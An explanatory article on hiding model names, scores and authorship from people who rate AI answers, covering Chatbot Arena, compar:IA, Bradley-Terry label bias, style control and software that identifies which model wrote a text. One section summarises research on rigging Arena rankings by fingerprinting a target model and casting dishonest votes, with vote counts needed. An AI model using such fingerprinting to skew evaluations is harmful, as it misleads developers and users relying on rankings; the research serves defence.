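# Hiding model names, reward scores and authorship from people who rate AI answers

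## What preference raters are shown and what can be hidden from them

A preference rater is a person who says which of two or more AI-written answers is best, or gives each one a score. Companies train language models on these judgments, and public websites use them to rank models. Raters are supposed to judge the answer itself, but they may also know which company's model wrote it, what score a computer gave it, or that it came from the same AI tool that is helping them rate. Blinding means keeping such information from raters, for the same reason that doctors running a drug trial don't tell patients who got the placebo. Unblinding happens when a rater learns the hidden fact, or guesses it correctly, before judging.

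### Pairwise comparison and its two uses

The usual task is pairwise comparison, in which the rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one, often with the option of calling a tie. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the public voting site of that name, favors this over marks out of ten because it is hard to get a large crowd to grade by one consistent rubric, which comparisons don't require. Some developers also ask how much better the chosen answer is. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a five-step scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-step scale with no middle, which forces a choice. Developers often discard these gradations afterwards and train on a plain win or loss. Both answers may be wrong, since a win means only that the rater preferred one to the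 other.

Ranking sites turn thousands of such votes into a league table. Developers use the votes for training, and *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the process. The developer first trains a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number predicting how much people would like the answer. Then the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers get high numbers. A shortcut skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the chosen and rejected answers, but the raters' task is the same.

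### Three things to hide

The obvious thing to hide from raters is model identity, meaning the name, version or maker of the model that wrote an answer. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), raters compared three systems in pairs, using spreadsheets of 150 rows, each covering one pair. Each row showed a user's question, a Response A and a Response B, but not the systems' names.

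A rater can see another model's score or verdict without knowing who wrote the answers, so hiding scores is separate from hiding authorship. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), raters saw the task, a reference answer, a short criterion and two anonymous responses. They did not see the automatic scores or any sign of which response the automatic scorer preferred. The usual worry about a visible score is anchoring, which *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes as starting from the displayed number and adjusting too little.

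Hiding an accurate score, though, takes away something that would help raters get the right answer. The reference answer helps them in the same way, and the researchers left it on the screen. The score is different because a developer who wants people to check an automatic scorer learns nothing from raters who copy it.

The remaining item that can be shown or hidden is which answer the assisting model drafted. An assisting model is an AI that helps the rater by drafting, criticising or checking answers. For example, a rater might compare two summaries of a long report while a side panel lists possible errors that the assisting model found in each. If the same model wrote Summary B and the screen labels it "drafted by your assistant", a rater who has found the panel useful could give B the benefit of the doubt. A more suspicious rater could conclude that the list of errors is biased against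 A and overcorrect in A's favour. Hiding the name of the company that made the assistant would not prevent either reaction, because neither depends on knowing it.

In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three raters scored 50 pairs of texts without seeing model identity, automated scores or one another's judgments. They also weren't shown each text's provenance, meaning whether it came from a person, a particular model or some mixture.

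### How the hidden information gets out

The model's name is the easiest thing to hide from raters, but some interfaces show it deliberately. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) has a mode in which users choose the models by name, and according to its *FAQ*, those votes do not count toward the rankings.

An answer can also reveal which model wrote it, for example when someone asks the chatbot who built it. Chiang and colleagues searched conversations for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "OpenAI" and "Anthropic" and dropped the ones that contained them. This kind of search is easy to run and catches the obvious cases, but it misses answers that describe the model's maker without using a listed word.

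File details can also reveal where an answer came from, and they are easy to overlook. A spreadsheet called "baseline_vs_new", a leftover column or the author field in a document's properties will undo the blinding for anyone who looks. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which uses language models as judges, stores the key linking anonymous labels to models separately, where the judges can't access it during the evaluation. The arrangement of the answers can help raters identify the systems even when the files contain no such details. If all 150 rows of a file compare the same two systems, a rater who notices one system's telltale habit in row 5 can use it to recognize that system in the remaining 145.

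Speed is harder to hide than a model's name because users experience it directly. If one answer appears in a second and the other takes ten, a regular user can make a decent guess at which model wrote each. Speed also affects people's judgment directly. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, users can think a model is less intelligent if it replies too fast. In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a tool that offers programmers two code completions at a time and holds back the faster one until both are ready, so programmers still wait but can't tell which model caused the delay.

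An answer's style can reveal which model wrote it, because models differ in how they open, how much they write and how often they use headings and bullet points. *A Consensus-Based Framework* removes model-specific formatting and stylistic markers "where possible", so some may remain. Removing more of them makes the model harder to identify, but if too much is removed, the judges are no longer comparing what the models wrote.

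### Shuffling the order is not blinding

Most of these studies also randomise which answer appears on the left or on top, because some raters favour whichever answer comes first. If Model X always appeared on the left, it would get that advantage every time. Shuffling gives both models the advantage equally often. Randomising the order is easily confused with blinding, but a study can do it and still show raters the models' names.

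Anonymous labels are weak blinding unless they are shuffled, because a rater who works out that "A" is the new model can identify it in every later comparison. The instructions in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* therefore warn raters that the letters are reassigned on every row.

### A label bias in the Bradley-Terry formula

How much could a leak matter? The standard way to turn pairwise votes into ratings gives a means of working it out. The Bradley-Terry model assigns each AI model a strength, s, and sets the chance that raters prefer model A to model B at

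P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

Equal strengths give 50%. Only the difference between strengths matters. Multiplying that difference by about 174 gives Elo points, the scale used in chess, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

Now let raters recognise A and like it a little more for being A. Call the extra pull b, in the same units as strength:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB + b)))

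If two models are equally good and the label's effect in A's favor is b = 0.2, A gets 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2)), or about 55%, of the votes. The ranking site would show this as a 35-point Elo lead, due entirely to the label.

That assumes every rater recognises A. Suppose the site hides the names and only 30% of raters still recognise A. If they choose A 55% of the time and the others choose it 50% of the time, A wins 0.3 × 55 + 0.7 × 50 = 51.5% of comparisons, and its false lead shrinks to about 10 points.

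On the text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on November 22, the first model led the second by 7 points, and the top ten were within 26 points of each other. A 10-point bonus against every opponent would have put the second model first, and a 35-point bonus would have done the same for the tenth. This doesn't show that Arena's ratings contain a bias of either size, but a bias too small for any rater to notice in their own voting would be large enough to change which model ranks first.

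Collecting more votes reduces random error but not label bias. With 100 head-to-head votes between two equal models, chance alone moves the result by about 5 percentage points either way (one standard error), or 35 Elo points, which is too much for the ranking to be trusted. With 10,000 votes that falls to 3.5 Elo points, and with a million to about a third of a point. The 10 points of label bias remain at every sample size, so more votes only narrow the margin of error around a wrong result.

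Shuffling which answer appears on the left cancels position bias on average. If the formula gives the left-hand answer a bonus of 0.2 instead, A gets 55% on the left and 45% on the right, which averages to 50%. Shuffling doesn't cancel the label bonus, because that bonus stays with the model on either side.

Screening out careless raters doesn't remove bias towards a company. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many preference labels are not real preferences, and they propose checking whether people give the same response when asked again or in different words. That is a sensible way to catch people who answer at random, but someone who reliably favours one company will pass unless the name is changed the second time.

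If every rater sees a model's name, a statistician cannot estimate b, the name's effect on votes, and subtract it. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, did something similar for length and formatting by adding them as extra terms to the Bradley-Terry regression. That works because the same model's answers vary in length. A model's name never varies, so the votes can be used to estimate only the sum of the model's strength and b. Separating the two requires votes on the same model with its name hidden or replaced by a false one.

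The formula is also only an approximation. Bakshi (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found that voters on Arena separate closely related models more sharply than Bradley-Terry implies, although correcting for this did not change the order of the leaderboard. The 35 and 10 points are therefore rough estimates.

### Why the bias matters more in training

On a leaderboard a label bias spoils some ratings. In training it can spoil the model.

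A reward model usually uses the same formula as the ranking site, but it calculates a score for each answer from the text of the prompt and the answer, instead of estimating a single strength for each AI model. Its input doesn't include the answer's author. Suppose it is trained on the votes from the example, in which the favoured model wins slightly more often than its answers deserve. It can account for the extra wins only by giving higher scores to features of the text that distinguish the favoured model's answers. If raters recognised the model by its style, these are the same features they recognised it by. When the developer then adjusts a language model to earn high scores, it drifts toward the favoured model's mannerisms, even though no person is recognising the favoured model at this stage.

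There is decent evidence that reward models magnify small skews of this sort. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train many popular reward models. When only one of the two answers was laid out as a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time, close to the 55% in the example above. The researchers then gave reward models trained on this data new pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. The models favoured jargon much more than the training data did, and they disagreed with the majority of human raters about it more than half the time. Across five features, the average correlation between a feature and people's choices was −0.12, compared with +0.36 for a strong reward model's choices. Some of that gap may reflect a change of raters,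 since the people who judged the new pairs had not labelled the training data. Jargon is also a different kind of feature from authorship, so the evidence is indirect.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question of authorship. The researchers took 4,800 answers and measured how much more probable each was under a particular language model than under a panel of others, a rough gauge of how much it reads like that model's own writing. This measure correlated only weakly with the scores from five reward models, at around 0.1 on average. For individual language models the correlation reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, which accounts for 4% to 16% of the variation in how the reward models ranked answers. The researchers could reduce a bias toward length with a simple correction inside the reward model, but they consider this bias too entangled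 with content for the same approach.

The reward models' preferences could come from raters who recognised certain models and favoured them, from raters who recognised none but liked one model's prose, or from one model writing better answers. The correlations can't separate these explanations, but they do show that reward models respond to features of an answer that could identify its author.

The risk that raters will favour a brand depends on whose answers they compare. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* recommends collecting comparisons on answers from the model family being trained. Raters then have no rival brand to favour, though they may still guess which answer came from the newer version. Public datasets are riskier because they pool answers from many companies' models. The Chatbot Arena votes of January 2024, for example, covered 50 models.

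## Chatbot Arena and compar:IA: voting before the names are revealed

Those votes came from a free website where anyone can ask two chatbots a question without knowing which ones they are. LMSYS, then a collaboration between UC Berkeley and several other universities, launched it as Chatbot Arena in late April 2023. It is the best-known attempt to hide model names from a large crowd, though it reveals them after each vote.

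### One battle, from prompt to reveal

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, such as a request to explain heat pumps to a ten-year-old. The site draws two models and shows their answers side by side as Model A and Model B. The visitor can keep chatting with both or vote straight away, choosing either answer, a tie or "both are bad". The names appear after the vote. If the visitor then continues the same chat, the site draws two new models.

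Lianmin Zheng, Ying Sheng and colleagues published the first ranking in a blog post in May 2023. It used about 4,700 votes on nine models and excluded votes cast after the names were revealed. Vicuna-13B, which LMSYS had built, came first. If voters had seen the names, a sceptic could have attributed that result to visitors favouring LMSYS's own model.

The rule still holds in 2026, and it also excludes votes from Side by Side, the mode with visible names mentioned earlier.

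The reveal is part of the site's appeal, because people want to know which model they liked. It also gives regular voters practice at recognising models, since they see the names right after comparing the answers. Chiang and colleagues expected most users to be hobbyists and researchers, who are also the most likely to know the models' habits from elsewhere. But about 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each, so most had little practice on the site itself.

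An early check offers mild reassurance that visitors weren't recognising GPT-4 Turbo and voting for it out of loyalty. Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to judge a sample of battles again, without names and with time to look up facts. In battles between GPT-4 Turbo and the much weaker Llama-2-13B, the public had chosen GPT-4 Turbo 81% of the time, and the two students chose it 89% and 87% of the time. Loyalty should have made the public's figure higher than the students'. However, careless voting pulls results towards 50% and could have hidden a small effect of loyalty.

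Hiding the names also helps researchers rule out explanations based on reputation. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month, while the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat in 2024. Voters who could see the names might have marked a model down because they had heard it was out of date. Arena voters could have done this only if they recognised the model, so rising standards are the better explanation.

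### The name filter

When a chatbot reveals its name, Arena uses the keyword search described earlier to drop the conversation. By then the user has already read "I am Claude, made by Anthropic" and voted accordingly, so the search only keeps that vote out of the ratings.

This deals with the most common case, in which someone asks both models who they are. It should also catch a user who types "are you GPT-4?" and gets an evasive reply, because the question itself contains the name. It probably discards some valid votes too, since a plain search for "Claude" would throw out a question about Claude Monet. That reduces the amount of data but shouldn't favour any model.

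Some names are hard to filter. A strict search for "Meta" would discard conversations about metadata, while a loose one would let some of the company's models through. The search can't find a new model's name until it is added to the list, and it can't help when voters can identify a model by its style. *InterPol* (2026), a study of attacks on arena anonymity, trains software to recognise a chosen model from its answers alone. Chiang and colleagues described the filter in 2024, and Arena's current FAQ doesn't mention it.

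### Codenamed models

Companies also use Arena to try out models they haven't released. Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, each of these models gets its own codename. The model stays on the site until it has at least 1,000 votes and a stable rating, or until the company withdraws it. Arena then sends the company the results privately and also shares conversation data.

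These voters know less than usual, because even the reveal shows only a codename like "kronus" or "pineapple". The company knows which model is its own, much like a drug manufacturer that reads the trial results and decides what to do next while the patients still don't know which treatment they received.

That knowledge lets a company tailor a model to the voters. Willison (2025) quotes an April 2025 statement in which Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Hiding the name keeps people from rewarding a brand, but a company can still build a model to please them, even if every vote is blind.

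A codename can also attract attention. According to Arena's *March 2026* (2026), an anonymous image model that appeared on August 12, 2025 quickly became the most-voted model in the site's history. It was built on Google's Gemini, and Google released it two weeks later. Visitors who come to the site looking for a mystery model already have expectations about it, even if they can't name its maker.

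### Asking the models who they are

For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the companies behind the codenames by asking the models. Between January and March 2025, their script ran 5,864 battles, about 150 a day. It opened with "Who are you?" or a longer version that also asked who had trained the model. It then asked a question that any two models should answer equally well, such as the capital of England, voted for a tie and recorded the codenames. The identity question should have made the name filter discard these votes, and voting for a tie was an extra precaution.

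The researchers used the answers to attribute 64 private models to 10 providers. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard alone. The model codenamed kronus identified itself as Meta's Llama 73 times. Another, raspberry, usually declined to identify its maker but named Amazon three times. The researchers could not attribute 14 other models to a provider, including kiwi and pineapple.

A chatbot's answer about who made it can be wrong. Several experimental routing systems from Arena's own team identified themselves as OpenAI or Google models, and the researchers correctly attributed them to Arena only because they knew about the project. Still, dozens of consistent answers from one codename are good evidence, and Arena's published response did not challenge the attributions.

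An ordinary voter can ask the same question in a few seconds. The filter should discard that vote, but the voter has now seen how the model writes and can use this to recognize it in later battles where nobody mentions a name.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* mostly makes a different complaint, that large companies could test many variants of a model and publish only the best score. Ratings contain some luck, so the best of many scores tends to be too high. Arena replied that any provider may test several variants and that its policy had been public since March 2024. It said the boost is only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and fades as new votes arrive. It also disputed the paper's figures on open models, and objected that a reported 112% gain from training on Arena data was measured on a separate benchmark with an AI judge. Eleven points would have been enough to change the leader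 in November 2026, but Arena now marks such scores as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Better blinding wouldn't settle this dispute, because a company can pick its luckiest score even when all the votes are honest.

### compar:IA, the French government's version

France's Ministry of Culture and its digital directorate, DINUM, opened a similar site to the public in October 2024. As *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes, users write a prompt, read two unlabelled answers, and either react to individual messages or vote on the whole conversation. The site then reveals the models' names, a description of each, and an estimate of the energy its answers used. The order matters because a voter who saw the energy figures first might favour the smaller model on principle.

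By February 2026 the site had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, with about 89% of the data in French. It requires no account, and schools and universities use it widely. Its voters may therefore know fewer models by their style than Arena's hobbyists do, although Termignon and colleagues think they are more interested in AI than the general public. Because there are no accounts, nobody can follow one person across conversations to see whether experienced voters start to favour particular companies.

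The government publishes the results as an open dataset called comparia-fr-arena. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed the 137,293 French-language votes in it that picked a winner. The site chose a random pair of models for 72% of these votes. Another 8% came from a mode that compares a large model with a small one, and 2% from a mode with only small models. Users picked the pair themselves for the remaining 19%.

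Unlike other compar:IA users, those who choose the two models by hand presumably know which models they are comparing, but not which model wrote which answer. Cnam's *Compar IA* (2025), a user guide from a French higher-education institution, presents the site as a blind conversation and then explains how to select the models by hand. Zilinskas and colleagues write that the site identifies models only after the vote, and they make no exception for hand-picked pairs.

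Voting with hidden names is much less blind than it sounds if the voter knows which two models are being compared. A vague sense that one model uses a lot of bullet points won't identify it among the 104 models the site offered in February 2026, but it may be enough to tell it from one known rival.

When Zilinskas and colleagues repeated their analysis on the random pairs alone, the main links between style and winning hardly changed, which suggests that hand-picked pairs hadn't caused those results. This comparison doesn't test whether users who picked a pair then voted for the company they liked.

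### How style control works

Both sites offer rankings that adjust for the way answers look. LMSYS introduced this adjustment, called style control, in August 2024, and Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain the method. It adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula from the previous section:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB + g × d)))

Here d is the difference in style between the two answers, and g is a weight for how strongly that difference is associated with winning. For length, d is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments that models process) differ by only 0.02 on this scale, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens, which are also 20 tokens apart, differ by 0.33. Headings, bold text and lists each have their own term. A regression then finds the models' strengths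 and the style weights that best fit all the votes.

Suppose two models are equally good, one always writes twice as much as the other, and g is 0.5. The longer answers get a bonus of 0.5 × 0.33, or about 0.17, which gives them 54% of the votes. Without the extra term, the wordier model would lead the ranking by 29 points. The term lets the regression attribute those points to length, provided that there are other battles from which to estimate length's effect.

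Li and colleagues found that length mattered most and that the ranking changed noticeably. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji and emotional tone to the features. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without style control.

### What formatting and word choice are worth

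The compar:IA analysis covers more features than the original version. One addition is word variety, which Zilinskas and colleagues measured as the share of distinct words in a moving 50-word window. Repetitive answers score low, and unlike simpler measures, this one barely depends on the answer's length.

The table shows how an answer's odds of winning change when it has one standard deviation more of a feature than the other answer. The final column converts the full model's estimate into a win rate against an otherwise equal answer.

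| Feature | Change in odds, formatting only | Change in odds, all features | Win rate between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word variety | not included | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | +19.0% | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | not included | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| Headings | +9.1% | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| Emoji | +3.5% | +3.3% | 50.8% |
| Code blocks | +0.8% | +2.4% | 50.6% |
| Lists | +6.6% | +1.7% | 50.4% |

The estimate for bold text falls by almost half after controlling for the other features, because longer answers also tend to contain more bold. The estimate for lists is no longer statistically significant. These estimates are correlations with winning and don't measure the effect of adding bold to an existing answer.

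None of the effects looks large, but they matter in a tight ranking. With every feature included, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. The live site, which turns style control on by default, showed even larger shifts on July 27, 2026. GPT-5.3 rose from 47th in the raw ranking to first in the adjusted one, while Mistral Medium 2508 fell from 2nd to 28th.

Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether adjusting for formatting makes the ranking more accurate by comparing the adjusted and raw rankings with seven capability benchmarks, which test models on tasks such as science questions and programming. The adjusted ranking agreed slightly less well than the raw one with all seven, although the differences were small enough to be chance. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium weren't in the broadest comparison, so it doesn't show whether the adjustment made their positions more accurate. A good model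 may use headings because they make a complicated answer easier to follow, and in that case style control wrongly lowers its score.

### Why style control is not blinding

Style control estimates how much a feature affects votes across all the models. The regression has no term for how voters respond to a particular model they recognise.

Suppose two equally good models give answers with the same length and the same amount of formatting. Some voters recognise model A by a phrase it often uses and vote for it because they like the company. Every style difference d in the formula is zero, so style control corrects nothing, and the full effect of those votes is included in A's estimated strength.

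The adjustment would do little better if voters recognised A by its bold text, because the weight on bold is the same for every model. If bold text identifies one company that voters like and another that they dislike, the two reactions partly cancel in that weight, and most of each reaction remains in the ratings of those companies' models.

The features overlap with those a voter could use to recognise a model. In the compar:IA data, bold text went with 29% higher odds of winning when the regression ignored which model wrote each answer, and 11% higher odds when it took the model into account. For word variety, the figure fell from 32% to 17%. Much of the raw pattern therefore comes from lasting differences between models, which a regular voter could learn. The votes don't show whether people liked a model's habits or the company they associated with them.

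### Comparing named votes with anonymous ones

To measure the effect of hiding names, researchers could compare votes on the same pairs of models with and without the names shown. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, although Arena has some of the data because it keeps Side by Side votes for research.

Even with the data, the comparison would be hard to interpret, because users choose the pairs in Side by Side. If models X and Y split the anonymous votes evenly but X wins 60% of the named ones, X's name might be the cause. But the people who choose this pair might also be mostly programmers deciding which subscription to buy. If X is better at programming, it could have won 60% of their votes even with the names hidden. An analyst could adjust for the topic of the prompt, but adjusting for users' reasons for comparing those two models would be harder.

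The closest evidence comes from an experiment that Arena began in March 2026. Arena converts 10% of its direct chat sessions, in which a user talks to one particular model, into battles between two randomly drawn models. It has counted the votes since May 12. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that a model had an advantage if it came from the same organisation as the model used earlier in the conversation. Arena now includes a term for this in its regression. It can estimate the term because the same model sometimes follows one from its own organisation and sometimes follows one from another. The entry doesn't give the size of the advantage.

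Some of these users may have recognised a familiar style and favoured it. Others may have been using that company's model because they like how its models write, which would be a real preference. A model may also be better at continuing a conversation that a closely related model started. Arena's correction removes the advantage whatever the cause, so it could be removing some genuine quality along with the bias.

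The sites could isolate the effect of the names more cleanly by letting users choose a pair as they do now, then showing the names to a random half of them before the vote. The two groups would then be alike on average, including in their reasons for choosing the pair, so any difference in the results would come from the names. Users of compar:IA's hand-picked mode already vote without seeing the names, so the site would only need to add the group that sees them.

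## How well software can tell which model wrote an answer

Researchers have measured how strongly an answer's wording points to its author, even with the name hidden, by getting software to identify the model.

### Counting words

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, tested 22 models from Chatbot Arena. They collected 50 answers from each model to every question, using ordinary chat messages in five languages, maths problems, programming tasks and unsafe requests. For each question they trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to separate one model's answers from all the others. The classifiers were right more than 95% of the time on the types of question where they did best.

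Huang and colleagues used a simple classifier that counted how often each word appeared in an answer and ignored word order. On English questions, its accuracy was 92% to 96% for the seven models they list separately. When they gave it only the number of words in the answer, its accuracy was still 67% to 78%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Identifying a model was easier in the test than it would be on a voting site. Half of the test answers came from the target model, and the classifier had already trained on about 40 of that model's answers to the same question. If such a site offered 100 models equally often, only 10 out of 1,000 answers would come from the target. A classifier with a 5% error rate would flag 9 or 10 of those, but also about 50 of the other 990, so about five out of six flags would be wrong.

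Word counts are also less reliable with newer models and unfamiliar questions. *InterPol* tested whether software could look at two answers to an ordinary Arena prompt and pick out the one by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. Word counts were right 71% to 89% of the time, and the paper's purpose-built detector was right 91% to 100% of the time.

### What gives a model away

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what makes different models' answers distinguishable. They trained a more powerful classifier on 10,000 answers each from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified the right model for 97.1% of answers it had not seen before, compared with 20% for random guessing.

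The researchers then removed possible clues one at a time. In a comparison of four smaller open models, accuracy was 96.3% before any changes. It fell only to 93.0% when the models were told to write a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and to 91.4% when they were told to use plain text without bold or lists. Shuffling the words of each answer into random order barely lowered accuracy, so much of the difference between models must be in which words they choose. The first word or word fragment alone gave about 50% accuracy.

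Word choice is only part of the explanation. When another AI rephrased or translated the answers, the classifier still got more than 90% right, and it stayed well above chance on summaries. Models also differ in what they say. Sun and colleagues report that ChatGPT tends to give detailed, in-depth explanations, while Claude is more concise and direct.

Cleaning up the text is unlikely to be enough to blind raters. Removing headings and bold takes away only a small part of the signal that software uses to identify the model, and even rewriting every answer leaves most of it in place.

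Related models are harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of the same model, Qwen2.5, accuracy fell to 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. Style therefore reveals less about which model wrote an answer when the models compared come from one family, as recommended earlier for training data, than when they come from rival companies.

### How many votes it takes to move a ranking

Someone who can identify a model can vote for it dishonestly. Huang and colleagues estimated the damage by adding simulated votes to a record of about 1.7 million real ones, assuming the attacker identifies the target with 95% accuracy. Moving one of the top five models by one place took between 163 and 3,125 dishonest votes, depending on the gap to its neighbour and how many votes the model already had. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes. Because the site draws models at random and the target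 seldom comes up, casting those votes required about 206,000 battles.

Models near the bottom had fewer real votes and were easier to move. The lowest-ranked one rose four places with 381.

The researchers ran all of this offline and told Arena about the weakness in August 2024. Several of the site's developers joined them as co-authors. The site already had protection against bots, a system for detecting malicious users, and limits on how often one person could vote. The developers began adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors. Arena said at the time that it knew of no attempts to rig the ranking.

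These defences make it harder for one person to cast thousands of votes, but they don't stop a sincere fan from recognising a favourite model and voting for it once or twice. The fan can pass a reCAPTCHA and log in, and two votes are too few to reveal a suspicious pattern. If thousands of fans do this, they could affect the ranking as much as a deliberate attack.

### Forty one-word answers

Even a one-word answer can help identify a model. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked 94 models for one-word replies to requests such as "Name a smell". Most models give the same few popular answers, but each also has some unusual ones that it repeats. If nearly every model says "lavender", one that keeps saying "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, stands out.

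Parikh first asked each model every question eight times and recorded the answers. To identify an unknown model, the method gives each candidate a score:

score = sum of log[(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1 × V)]

Here n is how many times the candidate gave that answer before, N is how many times it answered the question, and V is the number of different answers from all the models, plus one. Suppose V is 20, and in eight earlier tries model X said "petrichor" six times and model Y never did. The fraction is 6.1/10 = 0.61 for X and 0.1/10 = 0.01 for Y, so a single "petrichor" favours X by 61 to 1. Adding the logarithms has the same effect as multiplying these ratios across all the questions. The 0.1 prevents one unexpected answer from ruling a model out.

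Given five answers, the software identified the exact model that wrote them 28% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 78% with twenty answers and 92.5% with forty. Random guessing would be right about 1% of the time.

Parikh also ran a blinded test, using ten of the models under random code names on a second company's servers. The scoring program recorded its guesses before anyone read the key. It identified all ten models using the full set of 96 questions, and eight using the best twenty. In one of the two misses, the right model came a very close second. Because the sample was only ten models, the 95% confidence interval for the perfect score goes down to 69%.

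Companies often put hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message. These can change how a model answers, but using them to give a chatbot a new name and personality hides its origin only a little. Parikh tested 14 models with 31 questions, each asked twice. Accuracy in identifying the model was 98% without a system prompt, 89% with "You are a helpful assistant." and 86% with a made-up persona, "You are Ava, a friendly assistant." With other numbers of questions, the plain instruction lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 points and the persona lowered it by 9 to 16.

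The method can identify only models it has already sampled, so it would match an unreleased model on Arena to its nearest known relative. It also relies on dozens of one-word answers, which raters rarely see before they vote.

Such software may be more useful to the people who run blinded comparisons, because they need to know that the right model is answering. Parikh checked 96 services that sell access to open models, and 92 matched the model they advertised. One that claimed to run Meta's Llama 4 Maverick gave answers like those of Google's Gemma 4, identified itself as Gemma 4 when asked, and charged for exactly as many tokens as Gemma 4 would use. The provider said it was running Llama but didn't explain the token counts. A study that used this service would have credited Llama with Gemma's votes, even if it hid the model names from raters.

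### Naming the developer from a single text

Both the word-count classifier and Parikh's method need earlier answers from every candidate. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave ordinary AI models a single text and asked which model had written it. They supplied no list of candidates, no writing samples and no web access.

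The texts were 2,542 short stories, news articles and opinion pieces that 34 models from 11 AI labs wrote from the same 75 prompts. The researchers checked whether each of five AI identifiers named the right lab (such as Anthropic), model family (such as Claude Opus) and exact model (such as Claude Opus 5.5).

| Identifier | Lab, for texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Lab, for texts from the other eight | Lab, all texts | Family | Exact model |
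|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 59.9% | 41.0% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 49.7% | 31.6% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 44.8% | 27.9% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 22.6% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 11.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |

The three best identifiers almost always recognized texts from the three biggest labs. Language made little difference. Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 98.5% of those labs' French opinion pieces, so being in French gives a site like compar:IA no special protection. But the texts were mostly long, with a median of 874 words for news and about 2,000 for stories, and a two-line factual answer gives an identifier much less text to analyze.

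Exact versions were far harder to identify. Fable 5.2 identified the exact model for 64% of texts from the three oldest models in the test, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same lab instead. A new model's exact version is therefore fairly hard to detect, but knowing the lab is enough to sway voters who have feelings about the brand.

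The identifiers also explained their answers. They described GPT's writing as cautious and open about gaps in the evidence, with frequent aphorisms. They described Claude's as charitable to opposing views and dryly witty, with quiet endings. They said Gemini's writing piled up adjectives and clichés, and that its news articles contained invented sources. They also cited the spaces around Claude's dashes and the mix of curly and straight quotation marks in Gemini's texts.

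### When one company's model passes for another's

The three best identifiers attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, to Claude. They did the same with GLM-5.3, from Zhipu. Unfamiliarity with Moonshot doesn't explain the Kimi K3 errors, since Fable 5.2 had correctly attributed 93% of texts by the earlier Kimi K2.5 to Moonshot.

A likely cause is distillation, training one model on another's answers. Desai and colleagues cite a report by US agencies that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's output. They also compared the models' use of common words and punctuation, without using an AI judge, and Kimi K3 was again closest to a Claude model. Kimi K3's style really had moved toward Claude's, although this comparison can't prove how that happened.

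Such lookalikes make the 99.8% in the table less impressive. Fable 5.2 found nearly all of the 299 texts from Anthropic, but it also named Anthropic for about 290 texts by other labs. It was right only 51% of the time when it named Anthropic, and 39% when it named OpenAI. These percentages depend on the mix of models in the test and would be higher with fewer lookalikes.

Wrong guesses about which model wrote an answer can also bias votes. A voter who likes Anthropic and thinks Kimi K3's answer came from Claude may judge it more generously. This doesn't count as unblinding, because the voter hasn't learned who wrote the answer, but the vote still depends on a belief about the author. A check that counts only correct guesses would miss this bias.

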